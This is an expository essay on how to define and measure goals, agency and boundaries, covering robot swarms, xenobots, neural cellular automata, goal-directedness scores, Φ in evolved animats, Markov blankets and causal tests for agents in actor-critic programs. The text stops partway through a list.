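Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, objects to the word "computation". He calls the passive walker "pure physics walking" and says that bodies evolved to act in the world. Zahedi and Ay concede that a purely mechanical device doesn't calculate in the ordinary sense, but they keep the term because the walker was built to model what human legs contribute to walking.

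A more practical approach is to simplify the controller and see what the body can still do. In *Beyond Task Reward*, Zhang (2026) compared two simulated soft robots that walked almost equally well with their trained controllers. When Zhang replaced each controller with a simple rhythm that used no sensors, the first robot scored 5.93 and the second 2.12. With a different simple rhythm, the order reversed, and the first scored 1.66 and the second 2.06. Saying that the body does most of the controlling therefore means little without specifying the controller that does the rest.

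### A thousand robots with the same picture

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard programmed 1,024 small robots, called Kilobots, to arrange themselves into shapes such as a star. A Kilobot is about three centimetres wide, slides on vibrating motors, and exchanges infrared messages with others up to ten centimetres away. It can estimate the sender's distance from the strength of a message, but not the sender's direction.

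The robots start in a tight clump. A person places four seed robots beside it to mark where the shape should begin and which way it should face. All the other robots then follow the same rules:

1. Starting from a seed, numbers spread from robot to robot and rise by one each time, so a robot's number shows roughly how far it is from the seed.
2. Robots on the outer edge of the clump compare numbers with their neighbours to detect that they are there. They set off at random times, to avoid congestion, and follow the edge round to the seeds.
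3. A moving robot calculates its position from its distances to at least three robots that have already settled.
4. Once inside the shape, it keeps following the edge until it is about to leave the shape or is next to a settled robot with the same number. Then it stops.

The third rule requires three neighbours because the distance to one neighbour only places the robot somewhere on a circle. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third identifies the right one, provided that the three neighbours are not in a straight line.

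Each robot stores the program, a picture of the whole target shape, its own number and its own coordinates. It has no assigned place in the shape. When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, they packed together differently each time.

In a swarm of a thousand cheap robots, some are bound to fail, and one with a stuck motor can block all those behind it. A Kilobot can't detect this fault by itself, but it can compare measurements with its neighbours. If it should be moving but its distances from them don't change, it restarts its motors or signals the others to go round. A settled robot that another has pushed can detect that its distances no longer match its coordinates, and recalculate the coordinates. The full swarm made two shapes, each in about 12 hours. Both were slightly warped, but no one had to intervene.

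The picture sets the goal, since the same rules would build a wrench if the engineers loaded a picture of one. Control of the movements is spread across the swarm, but the goal is not, because every robot has a complete copy of the picture. Changing the picture in one robot would probably leave one robot out of place in an otherwise normal star. The swarm's persistence is also limited, because no rule would send the settled robots to rebuild an arm removed from the finished star.

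In National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, Rubenstein contrasts his robots with fire ants, which can form a bridge at the water's edge without a picture of one. He calls this "a whole other level of intelligence" that roboticists don't yet understand.

### A lizard that regrows without a picture

Neural cellular automata work more like the ants. As with the simulated faces that lost their eyes, they are grids of cells that all run the same small neural network, and each cell detects only its own state and those of its neighbours. Alexander Mordvintsev helped develop these automata, and Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that an email from Levin revived his interest in simulating nature.

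The automaton in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) grows from one cell into a picture of a lizard in about 50 steps. During training, a computer compares the result with a target picture and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After training, the cells don't use the target picture, and unlike the simulated cells that built a flag, they receive no coordinates and no measure of their success. Yet if someone erases part of the lizard, the remaining cells can grow it back.

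How well neural cellular automata maintain and repair a pattern depends on their training. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, the 2020 paper that introduced the method, compares three ways of training them. Some automata trained only to grow a pattern later lose it, because it decays or spreads out of control. Those trained to keep the pattern for longer often also regrow missing parts, even without training for repair. Training on damaged patterns makes repair much more reliable.

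*Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence* (Hartl, Risi and Levin, 2024) compares the numbers in such a network to a genome that holds the organism's building plan. On this view, the numbers determine the goal, since different numbers would grow a different animal. Every cell has a copy of them, just as every Kilobot has a copy of the picture.

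The network is no more compact than a picture, either. It has about 8,000 adjustable numbers, while a picture of the lizard at 40 by 40 pixels, with four values per pixel for colour and transparency, needs only 6,400. The main difference is that an engineer can change the Kilobots' goal more easily. Giving their star a sixth arm only requires a new picture, but giving the lizard a second tail would normally require more training.

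This suggests another way to interpret the two-headed flatworms. Their tissue might contain a rule for how cells respond to their neighbours, rather than a map of the body or a simple switch, and that rule could lead to more than one stable body.

A repair rule based only on neighbours works poorly when the same cells might belong to several shapes. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) notes that a damaged table can look like an undamaged chair. The bricks' designers therefore gave the cells a compressed description of the intended shape. Without it, neither the cells nor an observer could tell from the present arrangement whether the cells had reached their goal or needed to repair something.

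### Xenobots and anthrobots

A xenobot is a cluster of cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis*, usually less than a millimetre across. Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard described the first ones in 2020. A computer simulated many arrangements of passive and contracting cells and kept those that travelled furthest. Blackiston then built some of the best designs from frog skin and heart muscle, and the beating muscle moved them slowly across a dish.

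In 2021 the group reported a simpler kind of xenobot. When tissue that would normally become skin is taken from a young frog embryo and left by itself, it rounds up into a ball and grows tiny hairs called cilia. On a tadpole, cilia move mucus over the skin, but on a loose ball they propel it through the water. These xenobots swim for about ten days on energy stored in their cells, and they can close most of a deep cut in their own bodies within five minutes.

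Later that year the researchers put swimming xenobots in a dish of loose frog stem cells. The xenobots pushed the cells into heaps, and the larger heaps stuck together, grew cilia and became new swimmers within about five days. Some of these made heaps in turn. The process usually died out quickly when the first parents were spheres, but it lasted up to four generations when they were C-shaped, a shape the researchers found by simulated evolution and cut by hand. People had to supply fresh loose cells for each generation.

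Anthrobots, which Gizem Gumuskaya, Levin and colleagues described in 2023, each grow from a single airway cell taken from an adult human. They form without anyone sculpting them and can survive for several weeks. Some swim fairly straight and others swim in circles. When the researchers placed a clump of them across a scratch in a layer of human neurons, the neurons beneath the clump grew across the gap within about three days. The researchers don't yet know how the clump caused this.

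More recent work examines how the cells change in their new bodies. In 2025 Levin's group reported that simple xenobots differed in gene activity from frog embryos of the same age, and that sound affected how the xenobots moved. Another study that year found that gene activity in anthrobots differed extensively from that in the cells they came from. In 2026 Haleh Fotowat, Levin and colleagues described "neurobots", xenobots with added cells that develop into neurons. The neurons connected with one another and became active, and the neurobots moved in more complex ways than xenobots without neurons.

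Groups of xenobots gather inert grains of iron oxide into heaps, as they do loose cells. Calling the heaps of cells "offspring" suggests that the xenobots are trying to reproduce, but a simpler explanation is that they push along whatever they bump into. An experimenter could test this by offering them loose cells and inert grains of the same size and weight. Reproduction would be a more plausible goal if the xenobots collected mainly the cells and changed their route to do so when an obstacle was in the way.

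Healing is better evidence of a goal, because the tissue restores its shape after an injury. It is less clear that the tissue has a particular target shape. A C-shaped xenobot can keep its shape long enough to gather cells, which suggests that the tissue mainly preserves the shape it has rather than always returning to a sphere.

### Goals without a history of selection

Xenobots have no xenobot ancestors, so natural selection can't have favoured their form. If goals come from selection, then the function of their cilia is to move mucus, and swimming is a side effect. The first xenobots, which were driven by muscle, are harder to classify because a computer did select their designs for movement. But the computer selected simulated bodies using a standard that people chose, so this history is as much evidence of the designers' goal as of the xenobots'.

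Self-replication can start a new history of selection only if offspring inherit the differences that matter. The C-shaped parents produced round offspring, so the most useful difference was lost after one generation.

The self-maintenance account is more favourable to attributing goals to xenobots. A xenobot's cells repair themselves and keep one another in working order, so the cluster helps to maintain itself for about a week. On this account, a xenobot has the goal of staying alive, but not the goal of swimming or making heaps.

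Dennett's test gives a similar result. The prediction that a xenobot will close its wound is a good one, and we can make it without knowing how the cells do it. But if we assume that the xenobot wants to reproduce, we will wrongly expect it to ignore iron grains.

Xenobots interest Levin because their bodies have no history of selection. Evolution shaped these cells to build a frog, yet they can build a different working body without genetic changes. He takes this as evidence that cells can solve problems their ancestors never faced. A sceptic could reply that embryologists have long seen the tissue used to make xenobots form ciliated skin when they remove it from an embryo. If the tissue does this by default, we don't need a new goal to explain the xenobot's body. Starting with sheets, tubes and clumps of the same cells would help to decide between these views. Levin's case would be stronger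 if they all became the same kind of body by different routes.

### The maker's goal and the system's own

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson argued in 2013 that an organism's purpose is to maintain itself, whereas a machine's is to serve the ends of its maker or user. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reach a similar conclusion. An organism comes from earlier organisms, makes its own materials, and must find food and avoid becoming food. Its functions also depend on those materials, whereas a hammer can be made of anything hard enough. They argue that a machine's apparent agency therefore belongs to the people who made it. They also ask whether an artificial agent or its creator would judge if the agent had succeeded.

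This is convincing for the Kilobots. A lopsided star is a failure for Rubenstein's team, but it doesn't harm the robots. Xenobots are a harder case because Soto and Sonnenschein believe that only cells can have minimal agency, and xenobots are made entirely of cells. These cells come from an unbroken line of organisms and make many of their own components. Soto and Sonnenschein could still deny that the cluster is an agent, since they say that an ecosystem contains agents without being one. But a xenobot heals as a unit, so the comparison with an ecosystem is less persuasive.

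In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) define a goal by a system's movement towards a preferred state, whatever the system's origin. The best reply to the view that a system's goals belong to its maker develops this idea by distinguishing the origin of a goal from the system that now has it. Breeders chose collies that would herd sheep, but the collie now heads off a straying ewe whether or not the breeder still cares about sheep.

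We can apply the same test to machines by asking what happens if the maker changes their mind. If Rubenstein had decided after six hours that he preferred a wrench, the Kilobots would have kept building a star until someone reprogrammed them, because the pictures stored in the robots determine the swarm's shape. A remote-controlled car, by contrast, turns as soon as its driver wants it to go somewhere else.

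Soto and Sonnenschein could answer that this shows what controls the swarm, but not whose interests the star serves. That distinction is fair, and it means the swarm can have a goal, in the sense of a state it tends to reach, without having anything at stake. A xenobot does have something at stake, because it could die if it stopped closing its wounds. If it stopped gathering loose cells, only the experiment would be affected.

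## Measuring goals and boundaries in simulated animals

Whether a xenobot or a robot swarm has a goal depends on how we interpret particular experiments. A numerical measure would make these cases easier to compare. Simulated animals are well suited to testing such a measure because researchers can inspect every part of them and repeat any choice as often as they like.

### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system's score is how much better its behavior can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

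The goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes we take the agent to prefer. In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the mouse can tell which before it moves left or right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

A mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes, so the measure doesn't assume perfect choices. For each level of success, it uses the most random behaviour that achieves that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single choice, this makes the probability of each option proportional to

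e^(βU)

Here U is the option's expected utility and β is how reliably the mouse picks the better option. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. If β is ln 3, it is nine times as likely to go towards the cheese as away from it.

The researchers use whichever β best predicts the mouse. The score is then the average, over the mouse's choices, of

ln(probability if it pursues the goal) − ln(probability if it chooses at random)

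Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best β is ln 3, and the first term averages 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. The second term is ln ½ = −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the mouse makes ten choices and nine are towards the cheese, that record is about 40 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under random choice.

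| Share of choices towards the cheese | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The mouse in the last row reliably avoids cheese, yet it scores as high as a mouse that reliably finds cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because the highest possible score rises with the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten separate two-way choices and is right 80 per cent of the time scores 1.9, more than a perfect mouse that chooses only once. The score also mixes motivation with ability, since a mouse with a poor sense of smell will score lower however much it wants the cheese. Similarly, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent on a grid chose the best move less often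 when it was further from its goal.

### What the researcher decides first

Before calculating a score, researchers must decide which events are the mouse's choices, what information and options it has, and which outcomes might matter to it. These decisions fix the boundary between the mouse and its surroundings. Researchers must also be able to try out other behaviour in the same environment, so observing the mouse is not enough.

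The score can depend on which options a researcher lists, and the formula doesn't determine which list is right. Suppose a marble starts on the left or right side of a bowl, and a researcher treats rolling left and rolling right as its options. The marble always takes the option that leads to the bottom, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the bottom, the same as a perfect mouse. If the researcher instead treats the marble as having only one option, it scores 0.

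If researchers don't know the goal, they can search through many utility functions and keep the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best possible behaviour each time.

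| Squares in the goal | Score for the goal the researchers set | Score for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More kinds of behaviour can reach a larger goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true goal does. The search therefore attributes a narrower goal to the agent than the researchers gave it. With a one-square goal, the function the search found scored slightly below the true goal because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best function.

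Starting the agent in a different place might reveal the mistake, since other goal squares would then be nearest. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which researchers apply it. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the grid.

The measure also can't show that a system is pursuing a distant goal rather than a nearer one that leads to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an intermediate outcome screens off a system's decisions from a later outcome, the intermediate outcome scores at least as high as the later one. *E. coli*'s swimming affects its nourishment only through where the cell ends up relative to food. Some goal about that position will therefore score at least as high as the goal of being nourished, even though we would normally call nourishment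 the cell's goal.

### Is any such measure objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard's first example is a mouse in a grid without cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. The original paper already covers this case by proving that a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. They are right, but a score of 0 is no evidence of a goal, even when it is the maximum. The mouse may still want cheese, and an experimenter can find out by supplying some, as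 with the cat at the empty mousehole.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If being swallowed is the only outcome that counts, every behaviour does equally well and the score is again 0. If the time until the mouse is swallowed also counts, its direction may make a difference and the score can be higher. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how the researcher describes the outcome, but the two descriptions are different hypotheses about what the mouse wants, so it is reasonable for them to get different scores.

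A more serious difficulty is that we can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want cheese, or only cheddar, or only cheddar that it can eat now. Suppose a mouse chooses between cheddar and nothing in half the trials, and between cheddar and brie in the rest. If it always takes the cheddar, it scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheddar but only 0.35 for the goal of getting any cheese, because the second goal doesn't help us predict whether it will choose cheddar or brie. Without the brie trials, the two goals would have the same score.

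An experimenter can tell two goals apart if they predict different choices in some trial, but nobody can run every possible trial. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score depends on which outcomes researchers measure and how finely they divide them. The score can show that one goal fits better than another, but it cannot rule out a more finely specified goal that fits better still.

Rajcic and Søgaard next put two mice in the grid. The mice move at the same time, and each can see what the other does, so each decision depends on the other. The causal model then contains a loop, which the original measure doesn't allow. If the mice compete, each may also have to guess the other's strategy. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the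 number of possible decisions.

The original paper does not solve this problem. Recording the moves in time order would remove the loop, since a mouse can respond only to what the other has already done. If the second mouse follows a fixed rule, researchers can also treat it as part of the first one's surroundings. But treating it this way works less well if both mice keep learning from each other, and it does not settle whether to score the two mice separately or as a single agent.

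### A probe that could not find the task

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups that a straight line could separate. They then trained another program, called a probe, to tell from a network's raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance.

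Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. The experiment is weak evidence for this broad conclusion. The networks sorted points and did not act on anything, so "goal" here means only the task they had learned. Raw weights are also difficult to compare. If a hidden layer has ten interchangeable units, they can be reordered in more than 3.6 million ways without changing what the network does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limits of the probes might explain the failure.

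A network's weights and structure determine how it sorts any point, so the weights must contain information about the task in some form. Running the networks on points from both tasks should show which task each had learned. The experiment shows that these probes could not identify the task from the weights, but a better method might.

A different argument applies to any probe. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow. A perfect record of its brain might contain "yellow" and nothing about cheese. Whether the mouse has the goal of finding cheese would then depend partly on the world in which it learned to search. Yellow here resembles a marker rather than a goal, so even a successful probe might find only the marker.

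### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals to agency in general. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call these four choices a reference frame.

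The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of the first choice. When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The second choice is which causes to include in the model. We would not usually say that a wall hit by a wrecking ball caused its own fall, but we might conclude that it did if our model left out the ball.

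The third choice is what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so. The last choice is which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A mouse that always runs towards the smell of cheese changes direction when the smell moves, but it never changes its rule, so whether it is adaptive depends on this choice.

These examples show that a claim about agency is incomplete without a specified frame. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but the examples don't show that all frames are equally good. A frame that leads us to expect the broken thermostat to respond when someone turns its dial to 18 will give us a wrong prediction. They suggest that we might select frames by their usefulness for prediction or explanation, but leave this for later work. They have not yet defined frames mathematically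 or proved their main claim.

Better methods can also remove some of this dependence. An earlier algorithm by Zachary Kenton and colleagues identifies the mouse as an agent only if the researcher labels some variables in the model as "mechanisms". MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same causal model can be written with or without these labels, and their score is the same either way. Their score also deals with the old problem that a utility function that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour. Such a function scores 0 because it predicts no better than random choice.

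### Animats that catch blocks

Maximum entropy goal-directedness starts from a boundary the researcher chooses. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, asks whether a system's internal causes can determine its boundary instead. Her animats are simulated creatures at the bottom of a small grid. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. It has two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements between them, and each element is on or off.

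The animats began with no connections between their elements. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations, selected for how many blocks they correctly caught or avoided. Thirteen produced animats that never made a mistake. In six of these, the connections formed loops, so elements could affect one another in both directions. Albantakis compares an animat with such loops to one whose signals run only forwards, from sensors to motors.

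An observer would say that both animats are trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Because maximum entropy goal-directedness depends only on behaviour, two animats that moved identically would get the same score whatever their wiring. But according to Albantakis, only the animat with loops contains a causal unit distinct from its surroundings.

Her measure, Φ (phi), comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. It is based on how much the state of one element constrains the states before and after it. For example, if an AND gate with two inputs is on, both inputs must have been on, which leaves only one of four possible input states. To calculate Φ, researchers divide the system in every possible way and find the division that loses the least of this information. If some division loses nothing, Φ is 0.

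Suppose at each step element A copies B, and B copies A. If we cut the connection in either direction, one element's past no longer constrains the other's future, so every cut loses information. Now suppose A copies a sensor and B copies A. B sends no signal back to A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing and Φ is 0. Φ is also 0 for any other system in which signals run only forwards.

Φ also determines where the boundary lies. Among overlapping sets of elements, the unit is the one with the highest Φ. In the animat with loops, the unit consists of just two hidden elements. The whole animat is not a unit because nothing inside it affects its sensors and its motors don't affect its other elements. Albantakis argues that in the animat without loops, any boundary around a group of elements is arbitrary.

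The animat without internal loops may still have a goal in the sense of persistence and plasticity. Its movements change what its sensors detect, so its behaviour involves a loop through the outside world, which the calculation of Φ treats as background. A homing torpedo corrects its course through the same kind of loop.

Albantakis asks whether a goal could mean anything to the system itself, but she does not claim that the integrated animat has such a goal. The two elements in her example form at most three mechanisms, and she thinks a goal of this kind would require very many. Integration seemed to help in a harder task, in which animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. The task required more memory, and the animats evolved higher Φ. But a network without loops could solve any such task if it had enough elements and time, so we can't infer from skilled behaviour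 alone that a system is integrated.

Φ is also very hard to calculate. Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, say that the calculation is usually impractical for networks of much more than about ten elements, because it covers every combination of them at several levels. Nobody can calculate Φ for a flatworm's tissue or an ant's brain, so for now researchers can't use it to determine where the boundary lies in those cases.

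### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is another way to draw a boundary, and one that researchers have applied to much larger systems. It is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of his examples. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house, which sets off an alarm. A power surge can also set off the alarm, and a neighbour called Gloria may phone if she hears it. The blanket around "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. If we know about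 all four, learning whether Gloria called doesn't change the probability of movement. The surge belongs in the blanket because, when the alarm has gone off, knowing that there was a surge makes movement less likely.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use blankets to define the boundaries of living things. *Answering Schrödinger's question* gives the surface of a cell as an example. The blanket has sensory states, which the inside can't influence, and active states, which the outside can't influence. The outside world therefore affects the inside through the senses, and the inside affects the world through action.

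This is part of the free energy principle, which is meant to apply to all self-organising systems. According to the principle, a system that lasts must keep returning to a small set of characteristic states, so it can be described as if it keeps its sensations from being too surprising. The surprisal of a sensation s is −ln p(s). A sensation with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of 4.6, and one with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 0.69. Surprisal is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory uses free energy, which is easier to calculate and never lower than surprisal.

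On this account, a goal is a fixed expectation about future sensations, probably one that evolution has selected. An animal that expects to feel warm can't reduce its surprise by giving up the expectation, so it has to move somewhere warmer.

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket, so that blankets nest inside one another, from single cells up to a human being. This fits Levin's view that cells, tissues and bodies are all agents. With Φ, however, only one of several overlapping systems can be the unit. Olesen and colleagues suggest using Φ to find the most integrated level in a nest of blankets.

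They also looked for a connection between the two theories in evolved animats. As the animats became fitter and more integrated over the generations, their observations became less surprising. Surprisal and Φ also rose and fell together within individual trials. This suggests that an animat's integration depends indirectly on its relation to its surroundings, although Φ is calculated only from causes inside the animat.

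### Does the blanket belong to the model or the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues object that this literature confuses two uses of "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that scientists use to decide which variables to consider. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its environment. The mathematics supports the first use, but the second requires further philosophical premises. The alarm example shows the problem, because the cat and the power surge belong to the movement's Markov blanket but are not its physical boundary.

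*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both kinds of Markov blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one for static inference and the other for systems that change randomly over time. It adds that we can treat the free energy principle as a useful way of describing systems without taking it literally. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it gives up the claim that a blanket shows where an organism really ends. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think the two uses lie on a continuum, which a sharp distinction obscures.

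Researchers also dispute how common blankets are. Friston's theory assumes that they arise, under some conditions, when the inside and outside of a system have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) challenges this assumption for systems that are not at equilibrium, which include all living things. *On Bayesian mechanics* argues in response that essentially all physical systems have blankets of the right kind. It cites results showing that, in a very broad class of systems, the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as the system gets larger.

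If blankets are that common, having one does little to distinguish an agent from other things. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that finds blankets in data, but notes that the approach can't by itself determine which of the many blankets encloses a proper subsystem. In the slime mould, a researcher might find one blanket at the cell's membrane and another around the cell and its trail. Both could meet the definition, so finding them would not settle whether the trail is part of the system that seeks food.

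## A learning program and a voting country treated as single agents

Finding a system's boundary doesn't show whether the parts inside it act as one agent or as several. One way to find out is to describe the system both ways and check whether the two descriptions predict the same results when someone intervenes. A learning program with only two parts is a good place to start.

### An actor and a critic

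In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards. Many such programs combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor learns to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, while the critic learns to predict more accurately. Neither part's objective is to maximise reward, but the program as a whole seems to pursue that goal.

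Suppose the actor can press one of two buttons, which may open a door. A reward follows 90 per cent of the time if the door opens and 20 per cent of the time if it stays shut. The first button opens the door 30 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. If each reward is worth 1, an accurate critic will predict:

first button: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

second button: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

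The actor therefore presses the second button. If someone swaps the wires, the critic's predictions will gradually swap too, and the actor will change buttons. But if someone also freezes the critic, the actor will keep pressing the second button and receive 0.41 on average instead of 0.76.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

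The main example is a mouse on ice with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, but the mouse slips the wrong way on a quarter of its moves. Setting off to the right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the mouse slipped on three quarters of its moves, it would do better to set off to the left. A mouse that learned about the change and switched direction would pass the test.

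The test can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. The mouse's position therefore matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that made it. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, but designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most trained programs the same way, because a program that has stopped learning can't adapt its policy. By this reasoning, a bacterium that kept swimming towards a nutrient after the nutrient had become poisonous would not count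 as an agent, although its lineage might if it evolved to avoid the nutrient.

The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. In a model that includes a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint counts as a decision aimed at accuracy. If the researcher leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if only accuracy is left out, the goal becomes a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the model.

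The test identifies two agents in an actor-critic program. The critic adapts when someone rewires the buttons, but the actor does not adapt as long as the critic's predictions stay the same. The actor's goal is therefore a high prediction rather than a high reward.

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed to a reasonable-looking model of such a program in which only the critic is an agent. A standard analysis of that model implies that the program is not trying to influence the door or the reward, which is clearly wrong. Kenton and colleagues replied that the model should contain two agents, so an analysis designed for one doesn't apply. They also drew a simpler diagram, with a single agent that maximises reward, and said it was accurate too, but they did not show why.

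### When two descriptions agree

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supply the missing argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* using causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives an example that turns a model of individual voters into a model of three groups. If only the total number of yes votes in each group affects the result, we can replace the individual votes with three totals. Changing two votes in a group from yes to no then has the same effect as lowering that group's total by two.

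Jørgensen and colleagues extend this idea to models that contain agents. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe the parts as a causal game. This is a causal model that shows which variables are decisions and what each agent tries to maximise. It also includes the rules behind the variables, such as how the buttons affect the door, and how each agent changes its own rule when the other rules change.
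2. Write a simpler game, with a translation from the detailed one. The translation must cover both the values of the variables and the interventions that someone might make.
3. Check that the two games agree after every intervention that the translation covers.

The third step requires that

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

Here V stands for the variables in the detailed game and V* for those in the simple one. The function τ translates values, and ω translates an intervention y. The equation means that intervening on the parts and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as making the corresponding intervention on the whole.

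For the actor-critic program, the simple game leaves out the critic and has one agent, which chooses the button with the higher expected reward. In the detailed game, an accurate critic predicts the expected reward of each button, and the actor chooses the button with the higher prediction. Both games therefore lead to the same button, no matter how someone changes the wiring or the rewards. This match solves the puzzle because the single agent in the simple game does try to influence the door and the reward.

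The proof assumes that the critic has already learned to predict perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe where learning settles, not how it gets there, and that agents learning at the same time may cycle through strategies without settling. The simple game also has no critic, so it cannot predict the effects of intervening on one. For example, if someone made the critic overrate the first button, the actor would press it.

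The reward rule is the part that sets the program's goal. If someone rewarded a shut door instead of an open one, the program would learn to keep the door shut. Tampering with the critic can also change what the program does, but further learning would tend to undo the change.

### Excluding empty goals

A utility function that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour, so even a rock would count as an agent. Another empty goal is to do exactly what one does. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for this goal on their measure. Attributing such a goal to a system never leads to a false prediction, but it doesn't lead to a useful one either.

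Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the rules around it. This excludes the rock, but it still includes a machine that switches to an arbitrary new policy whenever its surroundings change, because every policy is equally good under a constant utility function. We must also require that the utility function helps predict which policy the system will adopt.

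The definition does allow Jørgensen and colleagues to prove that some groups are not agents. Suppose that the simple game is a valid abstraction and that every setting of its rules corresponds to some intervention on the parts. A decision in the simple game can't belong to a non-trivial agent if two further conditions hold:

- The parts that make up the decision all have fixed rules, which don't change when other rules change.
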